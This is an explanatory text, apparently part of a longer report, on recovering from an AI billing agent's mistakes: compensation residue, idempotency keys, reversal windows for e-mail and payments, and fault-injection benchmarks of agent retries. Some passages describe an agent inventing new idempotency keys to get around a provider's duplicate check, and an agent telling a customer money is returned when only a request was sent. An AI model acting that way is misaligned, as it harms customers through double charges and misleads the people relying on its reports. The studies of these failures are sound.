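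arc42 recommends comparing the records of all the services in a saga until no discrepancy remains unexplained. The payment company's records show 400 charges totalling 24,000 dollars and 396 refunds totalling 3,960, so the company has kept 20,040 dollars where 20,000 were due. The four failed refunds account for the difference. If the total had been 20,030, one customer would probably have received two refunds, which could happen if the team ran its refund program again after a crash. For this reason arc42 advises making every compensation, like every step, safe to repeat. It also recommends testing sagas in advance by making each step fail in turn, and by delivering a compensation before the step that it is supposed to counteract.

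The last column of the table shows the residue, which is what remains of an action after its compensation. Some of it should remain, because an accountant who finds only a 50-dollar charge could not explain why the bank moved 60. Some is a cost that the company can add up, such as the 32 dollars in fees and a few hours of staff time. The rest affects people outside the company, who may have missed a rent payment or entered 60 dollars in their books, and the company will learn of it only if they complain. The 15 failed compensations explain only a small part of the residue, namely the 40 dollars still owed, the duplicate records and the two parcels to bring back. Everything else would remain even if all 850 compensations had succeeded.

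### The case for accepting residue

A company could try to prevent residue by holding every action until somebody has checked it. Or it could accept some residue to work quickly. Designers of computer systems made similar tradeoffs long before AI agents existed.

According to *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009), Tandem's fault-tolerant computers in about 1984 copied every change to a backup process before confirming it, so a transaction could survive the loss of a processor. By about 1986, Tandem had made its systems much faster by copying changes in batches and guaranteeing the copy only when a transaction committed. A processor failure could now abort a transaction that would previously have continued. *Building on Quicksand* calls this an acceptable erosion, because programmers already had to expect that a transaction might abort for no apparent reason.

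Helland and Campbell also describe how many companies keep a copy of their database in a second data centre and send it the log of changes shortly after confirming each transaction to the user. If the first data centre fails in between, the second takes over without the latest transactions. In most such systems, staff then clean up by hand or the work is lost. The companies could avoid this by making every user wait until the second centre had received the log, but most find the delay unacceptable. A confirmation from such a system is therefore only probably true, and Helland and Campbell argue that designers should aim for behaviour that is "acceptable to the business" when it turns out to be false.

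That is a good argument for planning the clean-up, but it applies only partly to agents. Helland and Campbell assume components that either work correctly or stop, and the losses they describe fall in a short window around a rare failure. The billing agent kept working for three hours while getting every bill wrong. If that happens once in several years, a company may reasonably prefer making 15 manual corrections to delaying every bill. If it happens every month, the company would probably have to reconsider. Much of the residue also falls on customers, who had no part in the decision to accept it.

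If some residue is unavoidable, the people who notice it at least deserve an explanation. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail store that gives one. They wanted to protect the staff who run computer services from their own mistakes, which the studies they cite blame for roughly 20% to 50% of outages. Their system puts a program between the users and the mail server and records each request before the server handles it. If an operator finds that a setting was wrong, recovery takes three steps:

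1. The system rewinds, restoring everything on the mail server to a copy from before the mistake.
2. The operator makes the repair, such as correcting a spam filter.
3. The system replays the recorded requests, so that the repaired server processes again all the mail and all the user actions since the rewind.

The replay can produce a different mailbox from the one a user saw before. For example, a message that the user read in the morning may be gone because the corrected filter now catches it. The system keeps a fingerprint of what each user saw the first time and compares it with the result of the replay. If nobody had seen the old state, the system keeps the new one without notifying anyone, because the repair was meant to produce those differences. If a user had seen it, the system leaves an apology in the mailbox, with a list of the changes and the reasons for them. If a recorded action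 needs a folder that no longer exists, the system recreates that folder inside one called "Lost&Found".

It also has a rule for decisions based on the old state. Suppose a user read a message and deleted it, and the replay changes the text of that message. The user might not have deleted the new version, so the system cancels the deletion, notifies the user and leaves the decision to them. Korth and colleagues would class the deletion as a dependent transaction, and they aim to leave such transactions intact. Brown and Patterson prefer to keep anything valuable and let the user redo the action.

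They tested the system's speed with 10,000 simulated users. The extra program added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session with the server. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround for their storage equipment. The equipment could restore a copy in about 8 seconds if the operator gave up the option of reversing the rewind. The system replayed 8.8 requests a second, compared with the 6.7 a second that arrived at the busiest time. At those rates, replaying three hours of peak traffic would take about two and a quarter hours. They did not test whether users accept the explanations, but they expect so because users already accept mail filters that replace a suspicious message with a note.

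The billing company could use the same method for its customer database. Replaying the morning's legitimate requests on top of the 09:00 backup would restore the changes that loading the backup alone would lose. The company would need to have recorded the requests outside the database from the start. It would also have to leave out the agent's requests to the payment company, because replaying those would charge 400 cards again.

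Brown and Patterson's system manages the mail that users receive, and they decided not to try to unsend mail that has gone out. They do face a small version of the problem with bounces, the notices a sender gets when the server rejects a message. If a wrong setting makes the server reject good mail, the operator can correct the setting and replay the deliveries. But a sender who has received a final bounce may have telephoned instead or written to somebody else. The system can't detect this, so it does not deliver the message even though it now could.

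It splits the bounce in two to keep the choice open for longer. The sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying. The final bounce follows after a delay, typically four hours. If the operator corrects the setting in the meantime, the message arrives and the final bounce is never sent. The billing agent could similarly send an immediate note that a bill is on its way, then the receipt itself four hours later.

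## Why a timeout leaves an agent unsure what happened, and how idempotency keys help

At 10:15 on the bad morning, the billing agent asks the payment company to charge a customer 60 dollars and gets no answer. After 30 seconds, the program that runs the agent stops waiting and reports a timeout. The clean-up at noon relied on knowing which charges had gone through, but nobody at the billing company knows whether this one did. The agent may charge the customer twice if it sends the request again, or not at all if it moves on.

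Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, studies how agents deal with this uncertainty and lists five things that may have happened to such a request:

- It never executed, for example because it got lost on the way.
- It executed, but the reply got lost. This is a lost acknowledgement.
- It is still in progress and will take effect later, perhaps after the agent has moved on. This is a late commit.
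- It executed in part. A single charge can't do that, but if the agent had put ten charges into one request, the payment company's server could have stopped after five.
- It executed twice, because the network delivered the same request a second time.

The agent gets the same timeout whether the request was lost, the reply was lost or the request is still in progress. In Li's tests, a double delivery produces an ordinary confirmation, so the agent gets no sign of the duplicate.

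An error message can leave an agent as unsure of what happened as a timeout does. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells merchants to treat a request that returns error 500, a general server failure, as indeterminate, because it may still have had side effects. Other errors make the outcome clear. If Stripe rejects a request because its parameters are invalid or because too many requests have arrived at once, it does so before executing anything, so the customer has not paid.

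### Why more messages do not settle it

Computer scientists use a story about two generals to explain why no exchange of messages can remove this doubt completely. The generals' armies are on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley and will win only if they attack together. The generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation but then needs to know whether it arrived, and so on.

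Suppose some number of messages were enough, and take the shortest exchange that works. The enemy may capture the last messenger, so both generals must be ready to attack without that message. The exchange therefore works without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

Unlike the generals, the billing agent and the payment company don't have to act at the same moment, and the company doesn't have to know whether its reply arrived. As long as the connection recovers, the agent will learn that the company has acted if it keeps sending the request until it gets a reply. But the company may then receive the request several times, so somebody has to make the repeats harmless.

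### Why checking first can fail

After a timeout, an agent can check the payment company's list of charges and resend the request only if the charge is missing. This works for a lost acknowledgement, because the charge is on the list. It also works for a half-finished batch, if the agent sends only the missing charges. It can fail when the request is still in progress, because the list looks the same as if the request had never arrived.

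Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem for a request that the provider would execute again each time it arrives. The proof uses three durations:

- T is the longest the agent takes to get the customer charged if the original request never executes.
- L is how far the list of charges lags behind the charges themselves.
- D is how long after the timeout the original request takes effect, if it does.

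Li's first proposition is that if an agent always finishes the job within T when the original never executes, it will always create a duplicate when D is greater than T + L. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the original never executes. Only a new request can get the customer charged, so the agent sends one no later than T after the timeout.
2. Now suppose the original does execute, but only after D. The list can't show it until even later, so up to T the agent sees exactly what it saw when the original never executed.
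3. The agent bases its actions only on what it sees, so it sends a new request here too.
4. The payment company executes the new request and later the original, and the customer pays twice.

For example, suppose the agent has to finish within 10 minutes and the list of charges lags by 2 minutes. The request times out at 10:15. At 10:20 the agent finds no charge on the list, so it sends the request again and the charge succeeds. At 10:28 the payment company's server works through a backlog and executes the original request, charging the customer a second time. A more careful model would have made the same mistake, because at 10:20 there was no charge to find. A shorter delay than the proposition requires can also cause a double charge. If the original had executed at 10:19, the list would not have shown it until 10:21, after the agent had already sent the second request.

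In practice, requests sometimes keep running after the sender has stopped waiting. Stripe returns a specific error when a repeat arrives while the original is still executing, and warns that repeating the request under a new key can start a second operation.

The proposition assumes that the agent always finishes the job. An agent that never retries avoids this kind of duplicate, but some customers will not get a bill. The agent could also ask a person, but that helps only if the person can see or stop requests that the payment company is still processing.

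The proof also assumes that D has no known limit. If the payment company guaranteed that no request takes effect more than 5 minutes after a timeout, the agent could wait 7 minutes, to allow for the list's lag, and then check once. A missing charge would mean that the original request had failed. According to Li, few services publish such a limit. An agent can guess one, but if a few requests take very long, some will exceed any guess. In Li's simulations, which also covered actions such as publishing posts and sending e-mails, even the strongest models often duplicated an action whose original request was still in progress.

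### Why a key works where checking fails

An idempotency key lets the agent repeat a request without first finding out what happened to it. Li's second proposition assumes that the provider executes the request for each key at most once, answers repeats with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Under these conditions, an agent that keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement causes exactly one execution in all five cases.

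Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any duplicate the network delivers, so at most one copy takes effect. The agent keeps retrying until the provider acknowledges the request, so at least one takes effect.

| What happened to the first request | Sending it again without a key | Checking, then sending it again if the charge is missing | Sending it again with the same key |
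|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | One charge | One charge | One charge |
| Executed, but the reply got lost | Two charges | One charge, if the list is up to date | One charge |
| Still in progress | Two charges | Two charges, if the agent checks too early | One charge |
| Five of ten charges done | Five customers pay twice | One charge each, if the agent sends only the missing five | One charge each |
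| Network delivered it twice | Two charges, even if the agent sends nothing more | Two charges | One charge, if the first request carried the key |

Checking therefore works in some cases but can't help with double delivery, since both charges may exist before the agent has any reason to check. An idempotency key helps with double delivery only if the agent sends it with the first request.

### What the provider does with a key

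Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works in API v1, the interface that covers most of Stripe's services:

1. The merchant's software creates a key of up to 255 characters and sends it with the request. Stripe recommends a long random string, but the software can also derive the key from something like a shopping cart's ID.
2. Once Stripe has started executing the request, it saves the response under that key, whether it reports a success or an error.
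3. If another request arrives with the same key, Stripe compares its parameters with those of the original. If they match, it returns the saved response and doesn't charge the card again. If they differ, it returns an error.
4. If the original is still executing, Stripe returns a "conflict" error, and the merchant should wait and try again with the same key.
5. Stripe may delete the key once it is at least 24 hours old. A request that reuses a deleted key counts as new, and Stripe executes it.

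A request that Stripe rejects before execution begins leaves nothing saved, so the merchant can fix the problem and try again.

This falls short of Li's conditions in one respect. Stripe saves errors too, so a request that ended in error 500 gets the same error each time the agent repeats it with that key. The customer pays at most once, but the agent never learns whether the payment went through. The merchant has to look up the charge, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard, or wait for an automatic notification. Stripe also tries to resolve these cases itself but doesn't promise to resolve them all. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer interface that comes closer to the conditions. When an agent repeats a failed request, the interface tries the failed work again without duplicating side effects. It also recognises keys for 30 days instead of 24 hours.

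The guarantee ends when the provider stops recognising the key. Stripe tells API v1 merchants not to retry a request more than 24 hours after first sending it, with either the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened to it instead. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing service Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes, which could pass while an agent waits for a person to approve the retry. Cash App keeps responses for at least 30 days, but its keys work only within one server region. In an example from its documentation, a client sends a payment through one region and retries it through another, creating two payments. Software that switches regions whenever one stops responding would do this after a timeout, when it is unclear whether the first payment went through.

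Keys also fail if the agent doesn't use the same key for every attempt at an intended action. Li found that models sometimes made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, so the provider could not match the two requests. Li suggests that the program around the model should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

That program should probably store the whole request as well. A language model may write "October bill" as the description on the first attempt and "Bill for October" on the second. If both requests use the same key, Stripe would reject the second because the parameters differ. The rejection prevents a duplicate, but the agent still doesn't know what happened to the first request.

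A key can also be too broad. Suppose a customer pays an invoice in two instalments of 30 dollars each, and the program uses the invoice number as the key for both. If the requests are otherwise identical, the payment company treats the second as a repeat of the first, and the customer pays only 30 dollars.

### Why a restart can repeat actions

An agent that crashes while waiting for a reply, like one whose request timed out, cannot tell whether the request went through. If the payment company has already charged the customer, and the agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the charge, the agent charges the customer again.

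Workflow engines, which run long sequences of steps and resume them after failures, reduce this risk by recording the result of each step. Resonate's *Durable Function Specification* requires programs to wrap every call to the outside world in such a step. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning, but the engine supplies the recorded results instead of repeating those calls. A call can still be repeated if the crash came after the provider executed it but before the engine recorded the result, so the specification also requires side effects to be safe to repeat.

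Recording the intention before making the call doesn't close the gap either, because after a crash the record shows only that the agent was about to charge the card. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes three situations after a crash:

- If there is no record of an intention, the agent never sent the request.
- If there is a record, and the software can establish that it had not yet sent the request, it drops the intention and frees whatever it had reserved for it.
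- If the software may have sent the request, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not send it again. It may ask the provider for a receipt, if the operator has set up a way to do so for that service. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the software can flag the task for a person.

Zhang's rule is never to treat a timeout or crash as evidence that an action did not happen. In a test with a simulated provider and crashes at six points in the process, the software never sent a request twice. But without a receipt, it avoids duplicates by leaving some jobs unfinished, as expected from Li's first proposition.

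A crash usually leaves one action in doubt, but restoring the 09:00 checkpoint at noon would start the whole billing run again. If the team has also corrected the price, the agent would then try to charge each of the 400 customers 50 dollars, and the result would depend on how the program creates its idempotency keys.

If the program created a random key just before the charge, the restore has erased that key. The program creates a new one, the payment company treats the charge as a new request, and the customer pays 60 dollars and then 50. Stripe therefore advises merchants whose software may restart to save the key and reuse it for every attempt. The key has to be saved somewhere the restore doesn't affect.

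If the program derives the key from the invoice number, the restored agent sends the same key as before. The payment company sees that the amount is now 50 dollars instead of the original 60 and returns an error. The customer isn't charged twice but has still paid the wrong amount, and the agent gets the same error for all 400 customers. If the model can choose the keys, it may get around the error by making up new ones, in which case each customer pays 110 dollars in total. Even a key derived from the invoice number gives no protection if the team restores the checkpoint two days later and the payment company has deleted the old keys.

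Some programs number their steps and use each step's number as its idempotency key. This works if the steps always come in the same order, but an agent's model may choose a different order when it runs again, so step 12 could be a charge on the first run and a refund on the second.

### Why the proof for a workflow engine leaves out outside calls

Engines like these can hide crashes from the programs they run. *Durable Functions* (Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues, 2021) proves a kind of exactly-once guarantee for the Microsoft engine of that name. The paper defines a simple model in which nothing ever fails and two more realistic models, which add the separation of computing from storage and the replay of recorded results. It then proves that the realistic models are equivalent to the simple one.

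*Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021), which presents a competing system, spells out the proof's assumption that everything anyone can observe is in a single durable store, which the engine manages and can update in one indivisible step. The engine allows two machines to work on the same item at the same time because only one of them can commit its result to the store.

Suppose two machines both take on the job of adding 60 dollars to a customer's balance. Each calculates the new balance, but the store accepts only one result, so the balance rises by 60 dollars once. If the job also includes a charge through an outside payment company, both machines send the charge, and discarding one machine's result doesn't cancel its charge. Zhang explains that the proof excludes outside calls because repeated attempts can create duplicates that are visible from outside. With outside calls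 included, the statement would be false unless it also assumed something about the payment company, such as that it honours idempotency keys.

*Fault-tolerant and Transactional Stateful Serverless Workflows (extended version)* (2020) describes Beldi, a system for running small programs in the cloud. Beldi guarantees that calls made through its own interface happen exactly once, but it guarantees only at least once for calls to functions that don't use the interface.

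Li's second proposition avoids the problem by relying on the provider's records. The payment company can save the key and the charge together because both are in its own database. But it also depends on outside organisations, such as card networks and banks, so it may face the same uncertainty with them. That may be partly why Stripe can't promise to resolve every failed operation.

### What a key does not check

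Keys can also make the clean-up safer. If the team gives each 10-dollar refund its own key and the refund program crashes halfway through, the team can run it again without paying anyone twice, as long as the keys have not expired.

Idempotency keys would not have prevented the wrong bills, however. If the program had attached a key to each of the 400 charges and the payment company had executed every one exactly once, each customer would still have paid 60 dollars. The payment company uses a key only to check whether a request repeats an earlier one, and nothing in the request shows that the price should have been 50 dollars.

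## What e-mail, payment and hosting services let a sender take back

After the billing agent has charged the wrong price and e-mailed the wrong receipts, how much the company can take back depends on the providers' rules. Many providers set a reversal window, a period in which a sender can cancel or undo an action. These windows range from a few seconds to a year or more, and during some of them the sender can only ask another organisation for help.

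### E-mail

Gmail users can click "Undo" right after sending a message. They can set the cancellation period to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, they cannot recall the message, as the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns the university's Gmail users.

Outlook.com, Microsoft's e-mail service for private users, has a similar option that also lasts up to 30 seconds. Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email* explains that the service delays sending, so the message has not left when the user clicks "Undo". Microsoft tells users that a message is "out of your control" once it has left.

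These buttons are meant for people using a mail program. The billing agent sends its receipts through a mail service, so the company would have to build its own delay. A 30-second delay would have let the company stop only one or two receipts at noon, because the agent sent 400 in three hours, or one every 27 seconds.

Microsoft's work and school accounts also let a sender try to recall a message after delivery. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, when the sender opens the sent message and chooses "Recall Message", the software tries for up to 24 hours to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox and sends the sender a report on the outcome.

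Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of which messages Outlook can recall. Its help page for users limits recall to unopened messages. According to its technical documentation for administrators, recall also deletes messages the recipient has read, unless an administrator has switched this off, and the notice in Outlook about unread messages is "no longer accurate". A sender who trusts the notice may not try to recall a message that Outlook could still delete.

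Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced an age limit for recall. By default, senders can recall a message for 365 days, and administrators can change this to anything from 5 minutes to 10 years. Even within the limit, a recall can leave several things behind:

- It does not reach copies that recipients forwarded by hand, or that their mail rules forwarded.
- If the organisation has placed a mailbox under a legal hold, searches for legal evidence still find the message.
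- A recipient who has read the message still knows what was in it.

Outlook used to delete recalled messages without telling the recipient, which left some people wondering where a message had gone. Administrators can now turn on a notice, but it is off by default. Brown and Patterson's e-mail store left an explanation whenever a repair changed something a user had already seen.

For years, users of Microsoft's mail service could recall messages only from mailboxes in their own organisation. In 2023 Microsoft gave privacy and legal reasons for not deleting messages from outside mailboxes. In July 2026 it announced, in *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), a feature that lets an organisation list other organisations whose staff may recall messages from its mailboxes. The feature is off by default, and recall attempts from unlisted organisations fail. By 18 August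 Microsoft (2026) had marked it as "rolling out" and expected to finish in early September.

Microsoft hosted both mailboxes all along, so the earlier limit was about permission. Waghmare and Sufi also list permission as a requirement for an exact restore. The billing company's customers have no particular reason to give a supplier that permission, and many probably use private accounts that don't have the feature, so all 400 wrong receipts would stay where they are.

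### Card payments

A merchant can take a card payment in two steps. It first authorises the payment, which places a hold on the customer's money, and later captures it, which collects the money. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can cancel an authorised payment at no cost before capturing it, but once a payment has succeeded, the merchant can only refund all or part of it.

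Stripe processes some early refunds as reversals. The original charge then drops off the customer's statement, and no separate credit appears. With a later refund, the charge stays on the statement and a credit appears about 5 to 10 business days later.

A merchant that refunds a payment doesn't get back the processing fee or any currency conversion fee, according to Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments*. The page explains that much of the cost of a payment consists of fees from banks and card networks. Stripe withholds no fees for reversals, however.

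These fees affect how the billing company should correct its 400 overcharges. Suppose, for illustration, that Stripe's fee is 2 dollars per charge. If the company refunds all 60 dollars to each customer and charges 50 again, it loses the 800 dollars in fees on the original charges and pays fees again on the new ones. If it refunds only the extra 10 dollars, it pays the fees once. Stripe's website for merchants can refund many payments at once, but only in full, so the company would have to issue the 400 partial refunds one at a time or write a program to do it.

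A refund can also fail, for instance because the customer's account has closed. The bank then returns the money to Stripe, which can take up to 30 days, and the merchant has to pay the customer another way. Stripe describes failed card refunds as rare, because the card issuer usually credits a replacement card or sends the money by other means. In the billing case, 4 of the 400 refunds failed, which may be more than would fail in practice. The team also learned of the failures unrealistically quickly. A real team could finish its clean-up, find that its records matched the payment company's, and discover a failed refund three weeks later.

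Refunds can themselves be mistakes, for example if an agent refunds the wrong customer. Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds for a short time, unless it has already processed them as reversals. Merchants can only do this on Stripe's website, so if an agent issues a mistaken card refund through Stripe's programming interface, a person has to cancel it.

The customer can also start a correction, by disputing the charge with their bank. For direct debits, where the merchant collects money from a bank account, Stripe warns that the customer may receive two credits if the merchant issues a refund while the bank opens a dispute. An idempotency key would not prevent this, because the bank's credit is not a repeat of the merchant's request. If a customer disputes a charge while a refund is pending, the refund can fail, and Stripe recommends responding to the dispute instead. The billing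 company would have to check for disputes before running its refund program, since some customers may have disputed the charge before noon.

### Bank transfers in the United States

US banks exchange payroll deposits, bill payments and direct debits through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network governed by the association Nacha. The sender of a faulty payment can have its bank send a reversal, which is a new payment in the opposite direction and does not need the recipient's consent.

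According to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. Nacha allows it only for particular errors:

- a duplicate payment;
- the wrong recipient;
- the wrong amount;
- the wrong date, if a debit went out too early or a deposit too late;
- certain payroll deposits connected with the end of someone's employment.

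If the billing agent had collected the 60 dollars by ACH debit, the overcharge would count as a wrong amount. But a reversal must be for the same amount as the original payment, so the company could not reverse just 10 dollars. It would have to return all 60 and then collect 50, and some customers might have spent the money in between. If an agent had paid the right supplier the right price for goods nobody needed, the company could not reverse the payment, because it would contain none of the listed errors.

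The recipient's bank can return an improper reversal. For a consumer's account, it has about 60 days after the reversal settles and first needs a written statement from the consumer. For a business account, it has two banking days. Even a proper reversal may not recover the money. Stockman Bank, a US bank, tells customers in *Reversals* that the receiving bank need not carry out a reversal if the recipient has closed the account or the reversal would overdraw it. Stockman also requires senders to act within 24 hours of discovering the error, so a company that notices a mistake on the first day has one day to reverse it, not five.

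A company that let an agent reverse payments for any reason that seemed sensible could break Nacha's rules hundreds of times in one large clean-up. Nacha classes a wilful or reckless violation as egregious if it involves at least 500 payments, or several payments totalling at least 500,000 dollars. For the most serious class of violation, the fine can reach 500,000 dollars per occurrence, and Nacha can direct the bank to suspend the sender.

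If no listed error applies or the five days have passed, the sender's bank can still ask the other bank to return the money. Since October 2024, it has been able to do this for any reason, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*. The sender's bank must indemnify the other bank, which may refuse the request. Since April 2025, the other bank has had to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days.

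### Instant payments

FedNow is the US Federal Reserve's service for instant payments between banks, and recipients can use the money immediately. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) do not let the sender reverse a payment on its own. The sender's bank can send a "return request" to the recipient's bank, which may agree to return all or part of the money, refuse, or investigate first.

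Banks should send a return request within 60 calendar days of settlement, though this limit doesn't apply to reports of fraud. The procedures strongly recommend that the other bank respond by midnight on the next business day and finish any investigation within 10 business days. If that bank agrees, it sends the money back as a new payment. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that instant payments are "final and irrevocable" and that the credit union can't guarantee it will recover the money if they enter the wrong account number.

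For five banking days, an ACH reversal can take money back without the recipient's agreement. FedNow allows a longer period, 60 days, but the sender can only ask for the money back.

SEPA Instant, the equivalent scheme for payments in euros, has two procedures for getting money back, according to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025). In a recall, the sender's bank asks for the money, possibly on the customer's behalf. Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a manual for banking software, lists the reasons for a recall as duplicate payments, technical problems and fraud. A customer who wants the money back for another reason needs a "request for recall by the originator". The bank could start a recall if an agent paid a supplier twice, but would probably have to use the other procedure if the agent chose the wrong supplier.

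The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) lists both procedures among the exceptions to normal processing. Both depend on the recipient's bank, which can reject the request. If it agrees, it can charge a fee, so the sender may get back less than it paid. The fee can include the loss from converting the money into another currency and back.

These procedures can also take a lot of work. *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banks' standards committee CFONB, describes recalls of non-instant SEPA transfers as requests that the other bank may decline and that involve "numerous manual interventions". If an agent sent several hundred transfers in a few minutes, bank staff might have to handle the recalls one by one.

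The table brings these rules together. The last column says what is left even if the correction succeeds.

| Action | How the sender can correct it | Time limit | Whose agreement it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message from Gmail | Undo send | 5 to 30 seconds | Nobody's | Nothing |
| Message from Outlook.com | Undo send, if switched on | Up to 30 seconds | Nobody's | Nothing |
| Message from a Microsoft work account to a colleague | Recall | 365 days by default; administrators can set 5 minutes to 10 years | Nobody's, unless administrators have disabled it | Forwarded copies; what the colleague has read |
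| Card payment that the merchant has not captured | Cancellation | Until the payment succeeds | Nobody's | No charge |
| Completed card payment | Full or partial refund | Begins once the payment succeeds | Nobody's, but the refund can fail | Usually a charge and a credit on the statement; the merchant's lost fees |
| ACH payment with a listed error | Reversal | Five banking days after settlement | Nobody's, but the recipient's bank can return an improper reversal | Two opposite payments |
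| Any other ACH payment | Request for return | The other bank must respond within ten banking days | The recipient's bank | Two opposite payments |
| FedNow payment | Return request | Within 60 calendar days, except for fraud | The recipient's bank | Two opposite payments; possibly part of the money |
| SEPA Instant payment | Recall or request for recall | Deadlines in the scheme's rulebook | The recipient's bank | Two opposite payments; possibly a fee |

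### Three things that users call undo

Users call all of these corrections "undo", but they work in three different ways.

- **A delay before the action.** Gmail's "Undo" button works because the provider waits before it sends the message. Cancelling an uncaptured card payment is similar, although the bank has already placed a hold on the customer's money. The correction is nearly complete because the main action has not happened yet. The price is that every correct action has to wait as well.
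- **An inverse operation run by the provider.** When Outlook deletes a delivered message, Stripe refunds a charge or a bank reverses an ACH payment, the original action has already happened. The provider carries out a second action against it, and people may have seen or used the result of the first one in the meantime.
- **A request that the recipient may refuse.** FedNow return requests and SEPA recalls only start a conversation between two banks. The sender gets its money back only if the other side agrees.

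When a sender recalls an Outlook message sent to another organisation, the provider deletes it without asking the recipient, but only if the recipient's organisation has agreed in advance.

An agent can easily mistake a request to reverse an action for the reversal itself. Suppose a company gives its agent a tool called "undo payment" that sends a FedNow return request. The service first confirms that it has received the request, and the other bank's decision arrives in a separate message. If the tool reports the first message as "success", the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way before the other bank has looked at the request. The tool should report the request as pending and check again later. The same applies to an Outlook recall, which may still be running after several hours, and a Stripe refund, which may fail after several weeks.

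Hosting companies, which run other companies' servers and databases, can offer the same three kinds of correction for deleted data. If a host keeps a deleted disk for seven days before destroying it, the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. If the host destroys the disk at once but has a backup, it can restore the backup as an inverse operation, though changes made since the backup will be missing. If the host's rules promise neither a delay nor a backup, the customer can only ask the support staff for help. Hosts can change these rules, as Railway has done, so companies need to recheck them from time to time.

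### How the same mistake becomes final

How a company can correct an agent's mistake often depends on how much time has passed. In the following two invented examples, the company can cancel a mistaken payment or delete a mistaken e-mail after a minute but not after a day. The first company captures its card payments every evening, and the second has set its e-mail recall limit to one hour.

| Mistake | After one minute | After one day |
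|---|---|---|
| The agent charges a customer 60 dollars instead of 50 | The company cancels the payment, and the customer has paid nothing | The payment is final. The company can refund 10 dollars, but the original charge stays on record |
| The agent sends a salary list to the wrong colleague | The company recalls the message, and Outlook deletes it | Outlook refuses because the message is too old |

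The results at the same two moments would be different with other services. If the agent had sent the salary list from Gmail, the company could not have unsent the e-mail one minute later. If it had collected the 60 dollars by ACH, the company could still have reversed the payment after one day, but after two weeks it could only have asked for the money back.

A correction can also become less effective before its time limit expires. The colleague may forward the salary list by hand after 10 minutes, and recall would then delete only the original. A supplier may withdraw a mistaken payment on the first of the five days, leaving too little in the account for a reversal. Acting sooner within the time limit therefore usually recovers more.

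### Whether anyone notices in time

A sender can take back an action only if the agent or its operator notices the mistake within the provider's time limit. In the billing case, somebody noticed after three hours. That was too late to use a 30-second undo button, except perhaps on the last receipt or two, but early enough for an ACH reversal or a FedNow return request.

An agent may also be slow to recognise its own mistakes. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, most of them question-answering tasks, errors typically went unnoticed for about two thirds of the run, equivalent to 40 minutes of a one-hour run. This suggests that a 30-second window mainly helps with mistakes that somebody notices at once, such as a message sent to the wrong address, and rarely with a wrong price that looks normal on every bill.

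Nacha requires a bank to respond to a request for return but lets it refuse, so a company can't tell from the rules how often requests succeed or what share of its money it would recover. It would need figures from its own bank.

A company can get more time by choosing a service with a longer window or by adding its own delay. Stripe recommends that businesses that issue many refunds soon after payment authorise and capture charges separately. If the billing company had authorised its charges in the morning and captured them in the evening, it could have cancelled all 400 at noon and authorised 50 dollars instead. No customer would have paid the wrong amount, although all 400 would still have received the wrong receipt.

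## Experiments on agents that retry after a failure

Li proved that when a provider accepts no idempotency keys, an agent that always finishes its job will sometimes duplicate a request that takes effect late. The proof does not show how often current models do this or whether they avoid the duplicates that a simple check would prevent. Four studies from September and October 2026 made tool calls fail on purpose and compared the agent's next steps with what had actually happened.

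### How the four tests work

Li's test, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, e-mail, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and then e-mails the finance team. The test software makes one request fail, and a ledger records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. Most runs used a simple loop around a model, but Li also tested the ready-made agent programs GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

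In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. They measured recovery only on tasks where the normal run succeeded, because if an agent cannot do a task without a fault, its failure with one reveals little about recovery. In the main study, the fault was always a lost acknowledgement.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) reduces the problem to one decision. The model reads that a call has timed out and that a lookup found no result, then chooses whether to retry, retry with a key, wait, stop, or leave the outcome unresolved. The paper works out what that choice would lead to if the original request had failed, was still running, or had succeeded without showing up yet.

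*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can finish the rest of a task when the outcome of one step is uncertain. A safety program checks each action the model proposes and blocks any that could do new damage.

| Study | Scale | Models | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 25,930 runs | Nine, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft | Models, agent programs, kinds of failure, and services with and without keys |
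| Sah and colleagues | 2,880 pairs of runs in the main study | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B; in a follow-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 | Normal and faulty runs; several ways of recovering |
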